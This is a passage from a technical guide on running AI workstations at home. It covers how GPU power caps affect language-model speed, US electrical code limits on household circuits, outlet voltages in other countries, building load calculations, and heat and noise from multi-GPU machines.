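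A power cap also slows language models less when they serve a single user, because memory bandwidth limits their speed and the cap usually leaves that bandwidth unchanged. The NVIDIA H200 that Ma and colleagues tested can do about 206 arithmetic operations in the time it takes to read one byte, while single-user generation needs only about one operation per byte. The arithmetic circuits can therefore slow down considerably before they limit generation speed.

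Processing a prompt is different because the card works on all the prompt's tokens together, using each parameter it reads for thousands of tokens. Arithmetic speed is then the limit, so a slower clock directly lengthens the wait for the first word of the reply. Training also processes text in large batches, as do servers with many users, though to a lesser degree.

On the H200, power caps from 280 W to the full 700 W changed single-user generation speed by less than 3 percent, because the chip drew under 300 W anyway and most of the caps were above that. The models had only about 4 billion parameters, and the software left the chip idle more than half the time, so a better-tuned system would draw more. With large batches and long replies, the draw came close to 700 W, and a 280 W cap cut speed by up to 44 percent.

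Ma and colleagues recommend fixing the clock at a lower frequency instead, which saved up to 32 percent of the energy used for generation with almost no loss of speed. This could help an owner who wants to save electricity. It suits an owner with a small circuit less well, because a fixed clock does not cap power and a heavier job could still exceed the circuit's limit.

### How much speed a capped card loses

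The most useful measurements for a private owner come from *vLLM throughput vs GPU power cap* (2026), a test that an owner published on GitHub. It used one 600 W RTX PRO 6000 and two 4-bit models from Alibaba: Qwen3.6-27B, a dense model, and Qwen3-Coder-Next, a mixture-of-experts model. The owner ran each model for five minutes at each of seven power caps, first with 32 requests at a time and then with one. The speeds below are in tokens per second, and those for 32 requests are totals across all the requests.

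| Cap | Dense, 1 request | Dense, 32 requests | Mixture-of-experts, 1 request | Mixture-of-experts, 32 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 W | 72.1 | 1,352 | 163.3 | 2,416 |
| 550 W | 72.1 | 1,358 | 163.1 | 2,473 |
| 500 W | 72.1 | 1,337 | 163.1 | 2,458 |
| 450 W | 72.0 | 1,382 | 163.1 | 2,431 |
| 400 W | 71.3 | 1,320 | 161.8 | 2,371 |
| 350 W | 68.6 | 1,202 | 159.0 | 2,228 |
| 300 W | 62.6 | 1,034 | 148.4 | 2,011 |

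The differences in speed between 450 W and 600 W are noise. The owner ran each setting only once and later traced the two dips at 600 W to software start-up and a brief drop in clock speed as the card heated up. At 400 W, the card kept more than 95 percent of its best speed in every case. At 300 W, it lost 9 to 13 percent with one request and 19 to 25 percent with 32 at once, which fits the explanation that batches depend more on arithmetic.

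For the dense model with one request, lowering the cap from 600 W to 300 W cut actual draw by 42 percent, from 511 W to 299 W. The clock fell by 44 percent, but speed by only 13 percent. Since the clock fell about as far as the power did, the small loss of speed must be due much more to the wait for memory than to the voltage effect. The test used one fixed prompt and 200-token replies and gives no separate figure for prompt processing, so it may understate the speed loss on long documents.

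Luo and colleagues found a much larger loss of speed at 300 W. Their two cards ran a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model at about 48 tokens per second for one request under caps of 400, 500 and 600 W, but 3.1 times slower at 300 W. They used the server version of the card, and 300 W is below the 400 to 600 W range NVIDIA lists for it. That may explain the sudden drop, but so may running the model at 16 bits or splitting it across two cards. With four requests arriving per second, the 300 W cap slightly reduced the energy used per token, which implies that speed fell by only about a tenth. The threefold slowdown is therefore probably specific to that card and job, but it's a good reason to test a cap before relying on it.

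The evidence on training is older. Puget Systems trained an image-recognition model on its four 350 W cards and kept over 95 percent of full speed with each card capped at 280 W, and 93 percent at 250 W. Four cards at 280 W draw about as much power as three at 350 W but finish more work, so an owner with a fixed power budget gets more done by adding a card and capping them all. The image model was tiny compared with modern language models, and fine-tuning a large language model may lose more speed under the same caps.

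### The 600 W card and the 300 W card

NVIDIA also sells the RTX PRO 6000 with a factory limit of 300 W, under the name Max-Q. The Max-Q has the same number of processing cores as the 600 W version, and the same 96 GB of memory and 1,792 GB per second of bandwidth. NVIDIA lists its peak AI performance as 3,511 trillion operations per second, 12 percent below the 600 W card's 4,000 trillion. These peaks assume a high clock speed that a card at its power limit may not sustain.

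*NVIDIA RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Max-Q* (2025), by the hardware vendor Boston, compares the two cards. On BERT, an older language model that analyses text but does not write it, the 300 W card peaked at 179 sentences per second while drawing 299 W. The 600 W card reached 215 while drawing 563 W. The smaller card delivered 83 percent of the speed for 53 percent of the power. That works out to 1.6 times the performance per watt, though Boston describes it as nearly twice.

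Boston's other AI results favour the 300 W card less. On DeepSeek-MoE, a mixture-of-experts model, it ran at 3.85 sentences per second, compared with 7 for the 600 W card, and did less work per watt. The comparison may not be fair, since the two runs used different amounts of memory and the 300 W card was running at 84 to 87 °C. In a test of pure arithmetic, the 300 W card was about a third slower with 16-bit numbers, a common format for training, and about 15 percent slower with 8-bit numbers. These arithmetic results are a better guide to prompt processing and fine-tuning speeds than the single-user speeds in the table.

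Puget Systems found the 300 W card 5 to 14 percent slower in most video and 3D work. VRLA Tech's *We Tested 4x RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Workstation Edition in One Machine* reports a loss of 10 to 15 percent per card for an unspecified job. Both companies sell workstations with these cards. Their figures are close to the 9 to 13 percent loss for single requests in the GitHub test, but they understate the loss on a machine that serves many users.

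### Four cards at 600, 350 and 300 W

Four of these cards together have 384 GB of memory, which is too little for the published files of Kimi K2.5 but enough for a 4-bit model with 397 billion parameters. In *Real-World Performance on 4x RTX PRO 6000 (SM120)*, an owner of four 600 W cards reports running such a model at 50.5 tokens per second for one user.

The power such a machine draws from the wall depends on the load on its other parts. An estimate of the highest sustained draw assumes that every card runs at its cap, the processor uses 350 W, and the memory, drives, fans and circuit board together use another 150 W. At 600 W per card, the parts need 2,900 W, and with a 94 percent efficient power supply the machine draws about 3,090 W from the wall.

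For single-user generation, a lower estimate is more realistic. The processors in Luo and colleagues' server used about half their rated power, and half the rating here would be 175 W. In the GitHub test, cards running the mixture-of-experts model drew only 483 W each under the 600 W cap, but almost exactly the limit under the lower caps. The speeds in this table are the 50.5 tokens per second reduced by that model's percentage losses in the same test.

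| Cap per card | Wall draw, all parts busy | Wall draw, one user | Expected speed, one user | Total speed with 32 users, relative to the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 W | 3,090 W | 2,400 W | 50.5 tokens per second | 98 percent |
| 350 W | 2,020 W | 1,840 W | about 49 | 90 percent |
| 300 W | 1,810 W | 1,620 W | about 46 | 81 percent |

Halving the cap from 600 W to 300 W lowers the highest wall draw by only 41 percent, because the processor, fans and other parts draw as much power as before. With one user, the machine draws about a third less power and runs 9 percent slower. Going from 350 W to 300 W saves only about 210 W but causes most of that slowdown, so 350 W is the better setting if the circuit can carry it. Long prompts would slow down more. If prompt processing slows as much as Boston's 16-bit arithmetic did, a document that takes a minute to process at 600 W would take about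 a minute and a half at 300 W.

The speeds are less certain than the power figures because the GitHub test covered a single card. Four cards that share a model have to exchange results and wait for one another, which should lower their average draw and reduce the slowdown from a cap. But if they slowed as sharply as the two server cards did at 300 W, the machine would produce only about 16 tokens per second.

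The 600 W configuration is also hard to achieve in practice. VRLA Tech built such a machine with a 3,000 W supply, which would leave only 100 W to spare at the estimated full load. It decided not to sell the design after the hottest card reached 89 to 90 °C. Its version with four 300 W cards passed the same tests with a 2,800 W supply.

A machine with 600 W cards capped in software draws about as much power as one with 300 W cards, whose limit is built in, but only while the cap is in place. Puget Systems set its caps with a driver command and warns that starting a large job without them could trip a breaker. Owners who cap cards to stay within a circuit's limit therefore need the computer to apply the cap automatically every time it starts, before any model loads.

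## Whether the building's wiring can supply it

The power available from an outlet depends on its voltage and on how much current the wiring can safely carry. Voltage is the force that pushes electricity through a device, and it stays close to 120 V at an ordinary American outlet. Current, measured in amps (A), is the amount of electricity flowing, and it rises with the load. For a computer with a modern power supply:

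*power in watts ≈ volts × amps*

Current heats the wires it flows through, so every branch circuit has a breaker that cuts the power if the current stays too high. One circuit often feeds all the outlets in a bedroom and some in the next room, and everything plugged into them shares its limit. At 120 V, a 15 A circuit can supply 1,800 W and a 20 A circuit 2,400 W, but only for short periods.

### Loads that last three hours or more

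The National Electrical Code (NEC), a model code that US states and cities adopt as law, sets a lower limit for long-running equipment. A load is continuous if its maximum current is likely to last three hours or more, according to EC&M's *NEC in the Facility, July 10, 2012* (2012). Schneider Electric's *NEC Information of Note* reproduces the rule for choosing a breaker, which amounts to this formula:

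*minimum breaker rating = non-continuous load + 1.25 × continuous load*

A machine that runs for hours can use only 80 percent of the breaker's rating, because the breaker and the wires must both be rated for at least 125 percent of the machine's current. At 120 V, that limits the machine to 12 A (1,440 W) on a 15 A circuit and 16 A (1,920 W) on a 20 A circuit. The margin allows for the heat that builds up over hours in a closed panel full of breakers.

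The code makes an exception for breakers and panels that a testing laboratory has approved for use at 100 percent of their rating, but this is unlikely to help a homeowner. According to a worked example in the National Fire Protection Association's draft of the 2026 code (NFPA, 2024), such equipment is typically unavailable even at 125 A, far above the size of a household circuit.

Whether an AI computer is a continuous load depends on how its owner uses it. The power draw rises and falls if someone asks a few questions an hour, but an overnight agent or a fine-tuning run can keep the machine near its maximum for much longer than three hours. Since slow home machines are best suited to unattended work, most owners should plan for the lower limit.

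A separate rule covers plug-in equipment, however long it runs. *The Code In Focus* (Miller, 2001) explains that the rating of any one plug-in device must not exceed 80 percent of the circuit's rating, which is again 12 A on a 15 A circuit and 16 A on a 20 A circuit. A 20 A circuit can have either 15 A or 20 A outlets, but if it feeds two or more outlets, a 15 A outlet may supply only 12 A. An owner with a 20 A breaker therefore still needs a 20 A outlet, recognisable by its T-shaped slot, to use 1,920 W.

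This rule doesn't stop shops from selling larger devices with ordinary plugs. Holt (2012) points out in *Code Q&A* that the NEC governs installations, not products, and that testing laboratories approve portable equipment that draws up to 100 percent of a circuit's rating. A machine's plug may therefore fit the outlet even if the circuit can't carry the machine all night.

These rules may have different numbers in different editions of the National Electrical Code. The 2026 edition moved calculations of a building's total load from Article 220 to Article 120. The rules for individual circuits stayed in Article 210, according to the contents list of Mike Holt Enterprises' textbook *Understanding the 2026 National Electrical Code, Volume 1* (2026). The 125 percent rule is in 210.20(A) for breakers and 210.19(A) for wires. The limit for plug-in equipment has moved from 210.23(A) to 210.23(B),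 which electricians cite in the forum thread *Nec 210.23 B 1-2 equipment ampacity limit on a circuit*. The older numbers will remain in use for some time because many states and cities have skipped an edition in the past ten years, according to Ode's *Code Change-Up* (2026).

### From the circuit to the power cap

An owner can work backwards from the circuit to find the highest safe power cap for each card:

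*cap per card = (circuit limit × power-supply efficiency − power for the other parts) ÷ number of cards*

The table applies this to the four-card machine from the previous section, with a 94 percent efficient power supply and 500 W for the processor and other parts. It assumes nothing else is on the circuit.

| US circuit | Short-term limit | Limit for three hours or more | Highest cap per card |
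|---|---|---|---|
| 120 V, 15 A | 1,800 W | 1,440 W | about 210 W |
| 120 V, 20 A | 2,400 W | 1,920 W | about 325 W |
| 120 V, 30 A | 3,600 W | 2,880 W | about 550 W |
| 240 V, 20 A | 4,800 W | 3,840 W | 600 W (no cap needed) |
| 240 V, 30 A | 7,200 W | 5,760 W | 600 W (no cap needed) |

A 20 A circuit can run the cards at 300 W, or at up to about 370 W if a single user leaves the processor half idle. A 15 A circuit requires a cap of 210 W per card, which is well below the lowest setting in the GitHub test, so the loss of speed is hard to predict. The driver also rejects caps below a minimum that varies by card. Removing one card would allow the other three about 285 W each but would remove a quarter of the memory.

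### The same machine in other countries

A higher voltage delivers the same power with less current. Britain and continental Europe supply 230 V, so a machine there draws about half the current it would in the United States. Japan supplies 100 V, so the same machine draws a fifth more current there than in the United States. The next table gives the current the four-card machine would draw with each card capped at 300 W (1,810 W total at the wall) and at 600 W (3,090 W total).

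| Outlet | Voltage | Current rating | Power at full rating | Four cards at 300 W | Four cards at 600 W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, ordinary | 120 V | 15 A | 1,800 W | 15.1 A, too much | 25.8 A, too much |
| US, 20 A | 120 V | 20 A | 2,400 W | 15.1 A, fits | 25.8 A, too much |
| Britain | 230 V | 13 A | 2,990 W | 7.9 A, fits | 13.4 A, slightly too much |
| Most of continental Europe | 230 V | 16 A | 3,680 W | 7.9 A, fits | 13.4 A, fits for short periods |
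| Japan, ordinary | 100 V | 15 A | 1,500 W | 18.1 A, too much | 30.9 A, too much |

A European outlet can safely supply less power to a machine that runs all day than its rating suggests. Portable electric-car chargers for household outlets commonly draw only about 10 A, because plugs and outlets can overheat during many hours at full current. At 230 V, that is 2,300 W, which is still enough for the four cards at 300 W or even 350 W. A tenant in London or Berlin can therefore plug in a machine that would need at least a 20 A circuit in Chicago.

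Low voltage can also reduce what the computer's own power supply delivers. Exxact's *4x GPU 3090 Systems w/ single-PSU*, a support page by a workstation builder, recommends capping each card in a four-card machine at 230 W on 110 V, 300 W on 115 V and above, and 350 W on 200 to 240 V. NVIDIA's DGX Station has the same problem in Japan. Bizon's *AI Station with NVIDIA GB300 Grace Blackwell Ultra Desktop Superchip* describes a version whose power supply delivers 1,600 W at 115 V and above, but only 1,300 W at 100 to 114 V. The cooling system can remove up to 1,400 W from the main chips alone, so an ordinary 100 V Japanese outlet cannot support the machine's full design load. A Japanese owner could avoid this with a 200 V outlet, which many homes have for large air conditioners.

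Data centres use the higher voltage everywhere, including in the United States. NVIDIA's *Electrical Specifications* for its DGX H100 servers notes that operators can install equipment certified for 200 to 240 V anywhere in the world.

### Real machines on American circuits

The clusters of small computers that run trillion-parameter models can usually comply with the rule. ServeTheHome's eight GB10 machines often drew up to 950 W, or 7.9 A at 120 V, and their estimated maximum is 1.2 kW, or 10 A. Thirteen such machines, the number needed to hold Kimi K3, would draw about 1.5 kW, slightly over the continuous limit of a 15 A circuit. But each has its own plug, so an owner could connect a few to another circuit.

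ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA DGX Station Systems Available At Last* (2026) gives the DGX Station's maximum as 1.6 kW and calls this the limit of a North American 120 V outlet. A 15 A circuit at that voltage is actually limited to 1,800 W for short use and 1,440 W for continuous use. Losses in the power supply add to the draw. Bizon lists a maximum input of 15 A at 115 V, which is 1,725 W, or about 14 A at 120 V. That is too much for continuous use on a 15 A circuit but acceptable on a 20 A one.

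The DGX Station may draw much less in practice. Bizon reports 1,000 to 1,200 W in a stress test, which would fit on a 15 A circuit, but the test notes list a graphics benchmark and an added graphics card, so the test may not have pushed the main accelerator to its limit. The added card doesn't raise the maximum because it shares the main chips' power budget, as ServeTheHome learned at the launch. Bizon supplies the machine with a plug for an ordinary 15 A outlet, which illustrates Holt's point about plugs.

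The venture capital firm a16z built a workstation with four 300 W RTX PRO 6000 cards. *Building a16z’s Personal AI Workstation with four NVIDIA RTX 6000 Pro Blackwell* (Mascorro, 2025) gives its peak draw as 1,650 W and considers it suitable for a standard 15 A household circuit. At 120 V, the peak is 13.75 A, so the breaker should hold briefly, but sustained draw at that level would exceed the circuit's limit for continuous use. Mascorro specifies a "dedicated" outlet but also says the machine needs no dedicated circuit. On a shared 15 A circuit, the peak would leave only 1.25 A for everything else.

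The 1,650 W figure is also the rated output of the workstation's power supply, which suggests that Mascorro took it from the label. If the supply delivered 1,650 W to the components at 90 percent efficiency, it would draw about 1,830 W from the wall, which is more than 15 A, so the workstation should be on a 20 A circuit.

The tinybox, a computer with four or six graphics cards, has two 1,600 W power supplies, each with its own plug, so that it isn't limited to what one circuit can supply. The manual, tinygrad's *tinybox*, tells owners to plug them into different circuits and to check by switching off a breaker and seeing which outlets lose power. Outlets on opposite walls may well share a circuit.

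Alternatively, tinygrad allows a single circuit of at least 30 A at 120 V or 20 A at 220 V. For long jobs, only the 220 V circuit could sustain the two supplies at full output, when they would draw about 3,400 W. The 220 V circuit can carry 3,520 W continuously, compared with 2,880 W for the 120 V circuit. For an ordinary 15 A outlet, the manual recommends capping each card at 150 W. Six cards would then draw 900 W, leaving about 450 W for the other parts within the outlet's continuous limit.

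James O'Beirne's guide *local-llm* (2026) describes running four 600 W cards at home at reduced power, but it is inconsistent about the circuit. O'Beirne writes that the machine runs on a single 110 V circuit (an older name for the 120 V supply) to avoid installing a 220 V one, with each card capped at 350 W. A few lines later, the guide gives a cap of about 260 W for a period with a single power supply "before the 240V circuit", which implies that O'Beirne did eventually install one.

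O'Beirne estimates 280 W for the rest of the system. At 260 W per card, the parts need 1,320 W and the wall draw is about 1,400 W, or 11.7 A, just within the continuous limit of a 15 A circuit. At 350 W per card, the wall draw is nearly 1,790 W, or 14.9 A, which needs a 20 A circuit or 240 V. The 260 W cap most likely applied to the 120 V circuit and the 350 W cap to the later 240 V one. Running the cards at 350 W on a 15 A bedroom circuit may well trip the breaker. O'Beirne calls the single-circuit arrangement "probably" unwise.

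On a household supply, O'Beirne's machine runs a 594-billion-parameter version of GLM-5.2 at about 80 tokens per second, far faster than the clusters of small computers. This version has about a fifth fewer parameters than the original because it was pruned.

*Building a 1-Outlet, 4-GPU Workstation* (Barrow, 2026) describes a machine designed for a rented apartment, where the wiring couldn't be changed. It has four older RTX 3090 Ti cards and had to run on one 15 A outlet. Barrow's example caps each card at 250 W. If the cards draw that much and the rest of the system draws 280 W, as in O'Beirne's machine, which has the same motherboard, the total is about 1,360 W at the wall.

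Barrow's trouble came from the power supply, which can shut down when brief spikes on all four cards coincide, even with a power cap. Barrow therefore recommends limiting the cards' clock speed as well. The finished machine reads about 250,000 scanned pages a day and can fine-tune a model with 2 billion parameters.

| Machine | Wall draw | Current at 120 V | 15 A circuit, for hours | 20 A circuit, for hours |
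|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight GB10 machines | 950 W, measured | 7.9 A | fits | fits |
| Barrow's four cards at 250 W | 1,360 W, estimated | 11.3 A | fits | fits |
| O'Beirne's four cards at 260 W | 1,400 W, estimated | 11.7 A | fits | fits |
| a16z workstation | 1,650 W, stated peak | 13.8 A | too much | fits |
| DGX Station | 1,725 W, rated maximum | 14.4 A | too much | fits |
| O'Beirne's four cards at 350 W | 1,790 W, estimated | 14.9 A | too much | fits |
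| tinybox, both supplies at full output | 3,400 W, estimated | 28 A | too much | too much |

### Tripped breakers, hot outlets and melted connectors

VRLA Tech (2026), which sells these machines, says insufficient electrical power is the most common reason a new server fails to work on its owner's premises. Breakers respond slowly to a slight overload, so a machine can pass a short test and then shut off hours later, when a long job or a heater on the same circuit has kept the current high. The owner loses any unsaved work.

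Breakers that detect arc faults, which are sparks from damaged wires or loose connections, can trip at a normal current, so a trip doesn't always mean the circuit is overloaded. The American electrical code requires arc-fault protection in bedrooms, living rooms and similar areas. If a circuit trips at once, even with the cards idle, the cause is probably a fault, and a lower power cap won't fix it.

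A hot outlet is more dangerous than a tripped breaker, because the breaker may never detect it. Heat at a connection follows this formula:

*heat in watts = current² × resistance*

A good outlet contact has almost no resistance. A worn or loose one might have 0.05 ohms, and at 12 A it would produce about 7 W of heat in a small plastic housing, enough to discolour or soften the plastic over several hours. The breaker doesn't trip because the current is still within its limit. Thin extension cords and cheap power strips can overheat similarly. Before leaving a machine to run overnight, an owner should feel the plug after an hour or two at full load and have an electrician replace the outlet if it is hot.

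Connectors inside the computer carry much larger currents because they work at 12 V. A 600 W card needs 50 A. Most recent NVIDIA cards draw their power through a single connector with six pairs of small pins. At 50 A, each pair carries 8.3 A if the pins share the current equally, not far below their usual rating of 9.5 A. If some pins make poor contact, the others carry more and can overheat. Owners of RTX 4090 and RTX 5090 cards have reported melted connectors. The DGX Station has three of the newer 12V-2x6 connectors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches DGX Station with its bleeding edge GB300 Grace Blackwell Superchip*.

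Fully inserting the connector is the main precaution. A lower power cap also helps, because halving the current cuts the heat at each contact to a quarter.

### Adding a 240 V circuit

Most American homes have 240 V at the main panel. The grid connection has two live wires at 120 V each, and appliances such as electric dryers connect across both. An electrician can wire a 240 V outlet for a computer by adding a double-pole breaker and a new cable. Most large computer power supplies accept either voltage, so they usually need only a different cord.

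A 30 A or 50 A outlet next to the panel costs roughly $500. The price rises if the cable has to run a long way through finished walls or the panel has no free space. Even then, the circuit costs little compared with four professional graphics cards. A 240 V, 20 A circuit carries 3,840 W continuously, enough for the four 600 W cards at full power. It also takes the machine off the circuit that feeds the lamps, monitors and vacuum cleaner.

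Larger machines need 220–240 V. The venture firm a16z runs a server with eight RTX 4090 cards on 220 V, according to *Building an Efficient GPU Server with NVIDIA GeForce RTX 4090s 5090s*. The cards alone are rated for a total of 3,600 W. With two server processors and the fans, the machine could draw about 4.5 kW, which is 19 A at 240 V and requires a 30 A circuit.

Small offices often have 208 V instead of 240 V because they take power from a three-phase supply. A 20 A circuit can then supply 3,328 W continuously, which is still enough for the four-card machine. Offices also change their equipment more often than homes do. In an example from EC&M, a company fills a former meeting room with disc copiers. If the electrician sized the circuits only for short loads, the company must run less equipment or rewire.

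### What the whole building can carry

The total power available to a building depends on its service, which consists of its grid connection and main breaker. Adding a circuit doesn't increase that total. At 240 V, a 200 A service, common in larger American homes, can supply 48 kW, and a 100 A service can supply 24 kW.

Few homes could run every appliance at once within these limits, and the code does not require it. An electrician estimates the highest likely demand by counting some loads in full and others in part. Under NFPA's *Working Draft of NEC Code-Making Panel 2 Meeting Output* (2024), the electrician counts the first 8 kVA of an existing home's load in full and the rest at 40 percent. (A kVA, or kilovolt-ampere, is nearly the same as a kilowatt for most of these loads.) A new car charger or new central electric heating counts at 80 percent, and any other new load at 50 percent.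 *NEC 2026 Load Calculations* (2026), by the software company Kopperfield, gives the same percentages for the published code.

One example is a house of 2,000 square feet (186 square metres) with electric heating, electric cooking and a car charger. The appliance ratings are typical.

| Existing load | Rating |
|---|---|
| Lighting and ordinary outlets, at 2 VA per square foot | 4.0 kVA |
| Two kitchen circuits and a laundry circuit, at 1.5 kVA each | 4.5 kVA |
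| Cooker | 12.0 kVA |
| Clothes dryer | 5.0 kVA |
| Water heater | 4.5 kVA |
| Electric heating | 15.0 kVA |
| Car charger | 7.2 kVA |
| Total | 52.2 kVA |

The calculated load is 8 kVA plus 40 percent of the remaining 44.2 kVA, for a total of 25.7 kVA, or 107 A, which leaves 93 A on a 200 A service. The four-card machine would draw 3.09 kW at full power on its own circuit, but under the code it counts as about 1.5 kVA because it is a new load, bringing the total to 113 A. Adding a 14 kW server instead, counted in full, would raise the calculated load only to 165 A, before any extra air conditioning to remove its heat.

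The 50 percent figure suits appliances that run occasionally, not a computer that works for days at a time. An owner who plans to run one continuously should count its full draw, even if the code permits counting less. For the four-card machine, this raises the total from 113 A to 120 A, which makes no practical difference on a 200 A service.

The four-card machine can matter on a smaller service, such as 100 A. Without the car charger, the example house would have a calculated load of 95 A, and adding the machine would raise it to 101 A by the code's method or 108 A if counted in full. With gas heating instead of electric, the total would be only about 83 A, even counting the machine in full. Heating and car charging therefore affect the building's spare capacity far more than a desk-side AI machine does.

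Owners whose calculated load is too high can use measurements instead. The code accepts a year of peak-demand records for the building, or in some cases a 30-day recording, and adds a 25 percent margin. If the example house never drew more than 60 A, the electrician would count 75 A. The four-card machine would add 13 A at 240 V, for a total of 88 A. Homes with solar panels cannot use the 30-day option because the panels can hide part of the demand.

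A power control system can also avoid the need for a larger service. It measures the current and reduces selected loads before the total gets too high. In an NFPA example, a new house has a calculated load of 121 A but only a 100 A service. The system slows or stops the 50 A car charger whenever the total exceeds 80 A, so the electrician can leave the charger out of the calculation and count only 71 A. A four-card computer would raise the calculated load to 84 A. EC&M's *Top 25 Changes to the 2026 National Electrical Code* presents these systems as a way to avoid an expensive upgrade when a panel or service is near capacity. They suit a household with an AI machine well because car charging can usually be delayed by an hour.

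These calculations apply mainly when someone adds a circuit. The allowance for ordinary outlets already covers a computer plugged into an existing bedroom outlet, so it needs no new calculation, though the circuit's own limit still applies.

### Why renters have less power to use

A homeowner can usually raise the available power from 1,440 W to 3,840 W for the price of an electrician's visit. A renter needs the landlord's permission for the same work and leaves the improvement behind when they move out. For this reason, Barrow treated the single 15 A outlet as fixed.

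Some renters have better circuits than the bedroom's. American homes must have at least two 20 A circuits for kitchen appliances and one for laundry. A machine in the laundry area could draw 1,920 W continuously if it has a 20 A outlet and the washing machine is off. An electric dryer's 240 V outlet can supply far more, but the renter would need distribution equipment with suitable breakers and couldn't use the dryer. A machine with two power supplies, like the tinybox, can use outlets on two circuits, but reaching the second may require running a cord across a hallway, which is a poor permanent arrangement.

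The apartments in a building also share an electrical service. The NFPA draft lets designers of all-electric buildings with 62 or more apartments count only 23 percent of the apartments' total load, because tenants rarely use everything at once. One tenant's AI machine makes no noticeable difference to such a building, but if dozens of tenants ran machines day and night, the 23 percent figure would become less safe, even if every apartment stayed within its own limits.

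For most renters, the practical limit is about 1.4 kW per circuit in the United States and less in Japan. That is enough to run a trillion-parameter model on a cluster of small computers, or to run four large cards at reduced power. In Britain and much of continental Europe, an ordinary outlet can supply a DGX Station or four 300 W cards if the wiring is sound and little else is on the circuit.

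## Removing the heat, and what liquid cooling makes possible on a desk

Every watt that a computer draws from the outlet becomes a watt of heat in the room. American manufacturers rate air conditioners in British thermal units (BTU) per hour, so an owner has to convert:

*heat in BTU per hour = wall draw in watts × 3.41*

NVIDIA gives both figures for its DGX B300 server, which draws 14.5 kW and gives off up to 49,476 BTU per hour.

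### A 1.5 kW machine in a closed room

Suppose a machine that draws 1.5 kW runs day and night in a closed room 4 metres square and 2.5 metres high. The air in the room weighs only about 48 kg, so the machine could warm the air alone by almost 2 °C a minute. In practice the walls and furniture absorb most of the heat at first. The room keeps warming until it loses heat as fast as the machine produces it:

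*final temperature rise = heat in watts ÷ watts lost per degree of difference*

A room like this, with thin inside walls and one insulated outside wall, might lose about 75 W for each degree it is warmer than its surroundings. The temperature would then eventually rise by 20 °C, from 22 °C to 42 °C. If the air, walls and furniture absorb 900 kilojoules per degree, the room warms by about 5 °C in the first hour, 12 °C in three hours and 18 °C in eight. Real rooms vary a great deal. An open door could halve the final rise, though the heat would spread through the rest of the home. Even the cluster of eight GB10 machines that ServeTheHome measured at up to 950 W would eventually warm the closed room by about 13 °C at that power.

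The room may become too hot for the machine before it becomes too hot for the owner. Supermicro's *GPU SuperServer ARS-511GD-NB-LCC* (2026), the specification sheet for the company's version of the DGX Station, gives an operating temperature range of 10 to 25 °C. A closed room that starts at 22 °C would pass 25 °C within half an hour. Bizon allows up to 30 °C for its version, which the same room would pass within a couple of hours.

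Ventilation can remove the heat if cooler air is available. Each cubic metre of air carries away about a third of a watt-hour for every degree it warms:

*airflow in cubic metres per hour ≈ 3 × heat in watts ÷ temperature difference*

Removing 1.5 kW of heat with air 10 °C cooler than the room takes about 450 cubic metres of air per hour, several times what a bathroom extractor fan moves. On a summer afternoon, when the air outside is as warm as the room, no amount of ventilation is enough to keep the room from getting warmer.

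The machine gives off 1.5 kW of heat, or 5,100 BTU per hour, slightly more than the smallest American window air conditioners can remove. Sunlight and the person at the desk add heat, so a unit rated at about 8,000 BTU per hour is a safer choice. A decent window unit removes roughly 3 W of heat for each watt of electricity it uses, so it needs about 500 W to remove the machine's heat. The computer uses 36 kWh per day and the air conditioner 12 kWh, which at 15 cents per kWh adds $1.80 to a daily cost of $5.40. Together they draw 2 kW, too much for continuous use on one 20 A, 120 V circuit, so the air conditioner should have its own circuit.

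Central air conditioning often removes less heat from a single room than its total capacity suggests. A system for a whole American house may remove 10 kW, but it divides the cooled air among all the rooms, and one bedroom's share typically removes less than 1 kW. The thermostat is usually in another room and doesn't respond to the bedroom's temperature. Portable units with a single hose lose some of their cooling because they blow room air outside and warm air leaks in to replace it.

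In winter the same heat is useful. Corke (2025), reviewing a liquid-cooled workstation for the architecture and engineering magazine *AEC*, found that rendering images was the best way to warm the office on a cold morning. The savings depend on the heating it replaces. A 1.5 kW machine running all day produces 36 kWh of heat. In a home with plain electric heaters, that replaces 36 kWh of electricity, so the computing costs nothing extra while the room needs the heat. In a home with a heat pump that delivers three units of heat per unit of electricity, the same heat saves only 12 kWh.

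### Why hot chips slow down and fans get loud

A chip is always hotter than the air that cools it:

*chip temperature ≈ air temperature + power × thermal resistance*

Thermal resistance is the number of degrees a chip warms for each watt it gives off, and a better cooler lowers it. With the same cooler and load, a room that is 10 °C warmer makes the chip about 10 °C hotter. When the chip reaches its limit, often around 90 °C for a graphics card, it reduces its heat output by lowering its clock frequency, which is called thermal throttling. This works like a power cap that tightens as the room warms, so a job that runs at full speed in the morning may slow down by the afternoon.

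Putting several air-cooled cards in one case makes this worse because each takes in air that its neighbours have already heated. This is why the hottest of VRLA Tech's four 600 W cards reached about 90 °C.

Before a chip throttles, the machine usually speeds up its fans. Airflow rises in proportion to fan speed, but noise rises much faster. By a standard engineering rule, doubling a fan's speed adds about 15 decibels (dB). An increase of 10 dB is ten times the sound power, which most people hear as roughly twice as loud.

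The quietest machine with a published measurement is the DGX Spark. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia DGX Spark review* reports a maximum of 37.5 dBA (decibels adjusted for the sensitivity of the human ear). At the other end of the range, StorageReview's *Comino Grando RTX PRO 6000 Review* covers a liquid-cooled machine with eight 600 W cards.

| Machine | Noise under load | Distance | Background noise | Source |
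|---|---|---|---|---|
| DGX Spark | 37.5 dBA | 46 cm | 33 dBA | Tom's Hardware |
| GB300 workstation | up to 55 dB | 1.8 m | 43 dB | Bizon |
| Comino Grando, eight cards | over 70 dB | not given | not given | StorageReview |
| Air-cooled servers with as many cards | 90 dB or more, typical | not given | not given | StorageReview |

Machines sound quieter from farther away, and the DGX Spark reading comes from a quarter of the distance of Bizon's, so the real gap is wider than the 17.5 dB in the table. Bizon's 55 dB is a little quieter than ordinary conversation, which is about 60 dB, but the machine may be louder at full load, since it drew only 1,000 to 1,200 W in that test. The 20 dB difference between the Comino and an air-cooled server means the server emits a hundred times the sound power and would sound about four times as loud. Many workplace safety guidelines recommend hearing protection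 for people who spend a working day at 85 dB.

### How liquid cooling works

An air cooler has to remove a chip's heat within a few centimetres of the chip, while a liquid cooler can carry it to the edge of the case, where there is room for a much larger radiator and larger fans.

The chip sits against a cold plate, a block of metal (usually copper) with narrow channels inside. A pump pushes coolant through the channels, where it absorbs the chip's heat. The coolant then flows through a tube to a radiator, which has thin passages with metal fins between them. Fans blow room air across the fins, the air absorbs the heat, and the cooled liquid returns to the cold plate.

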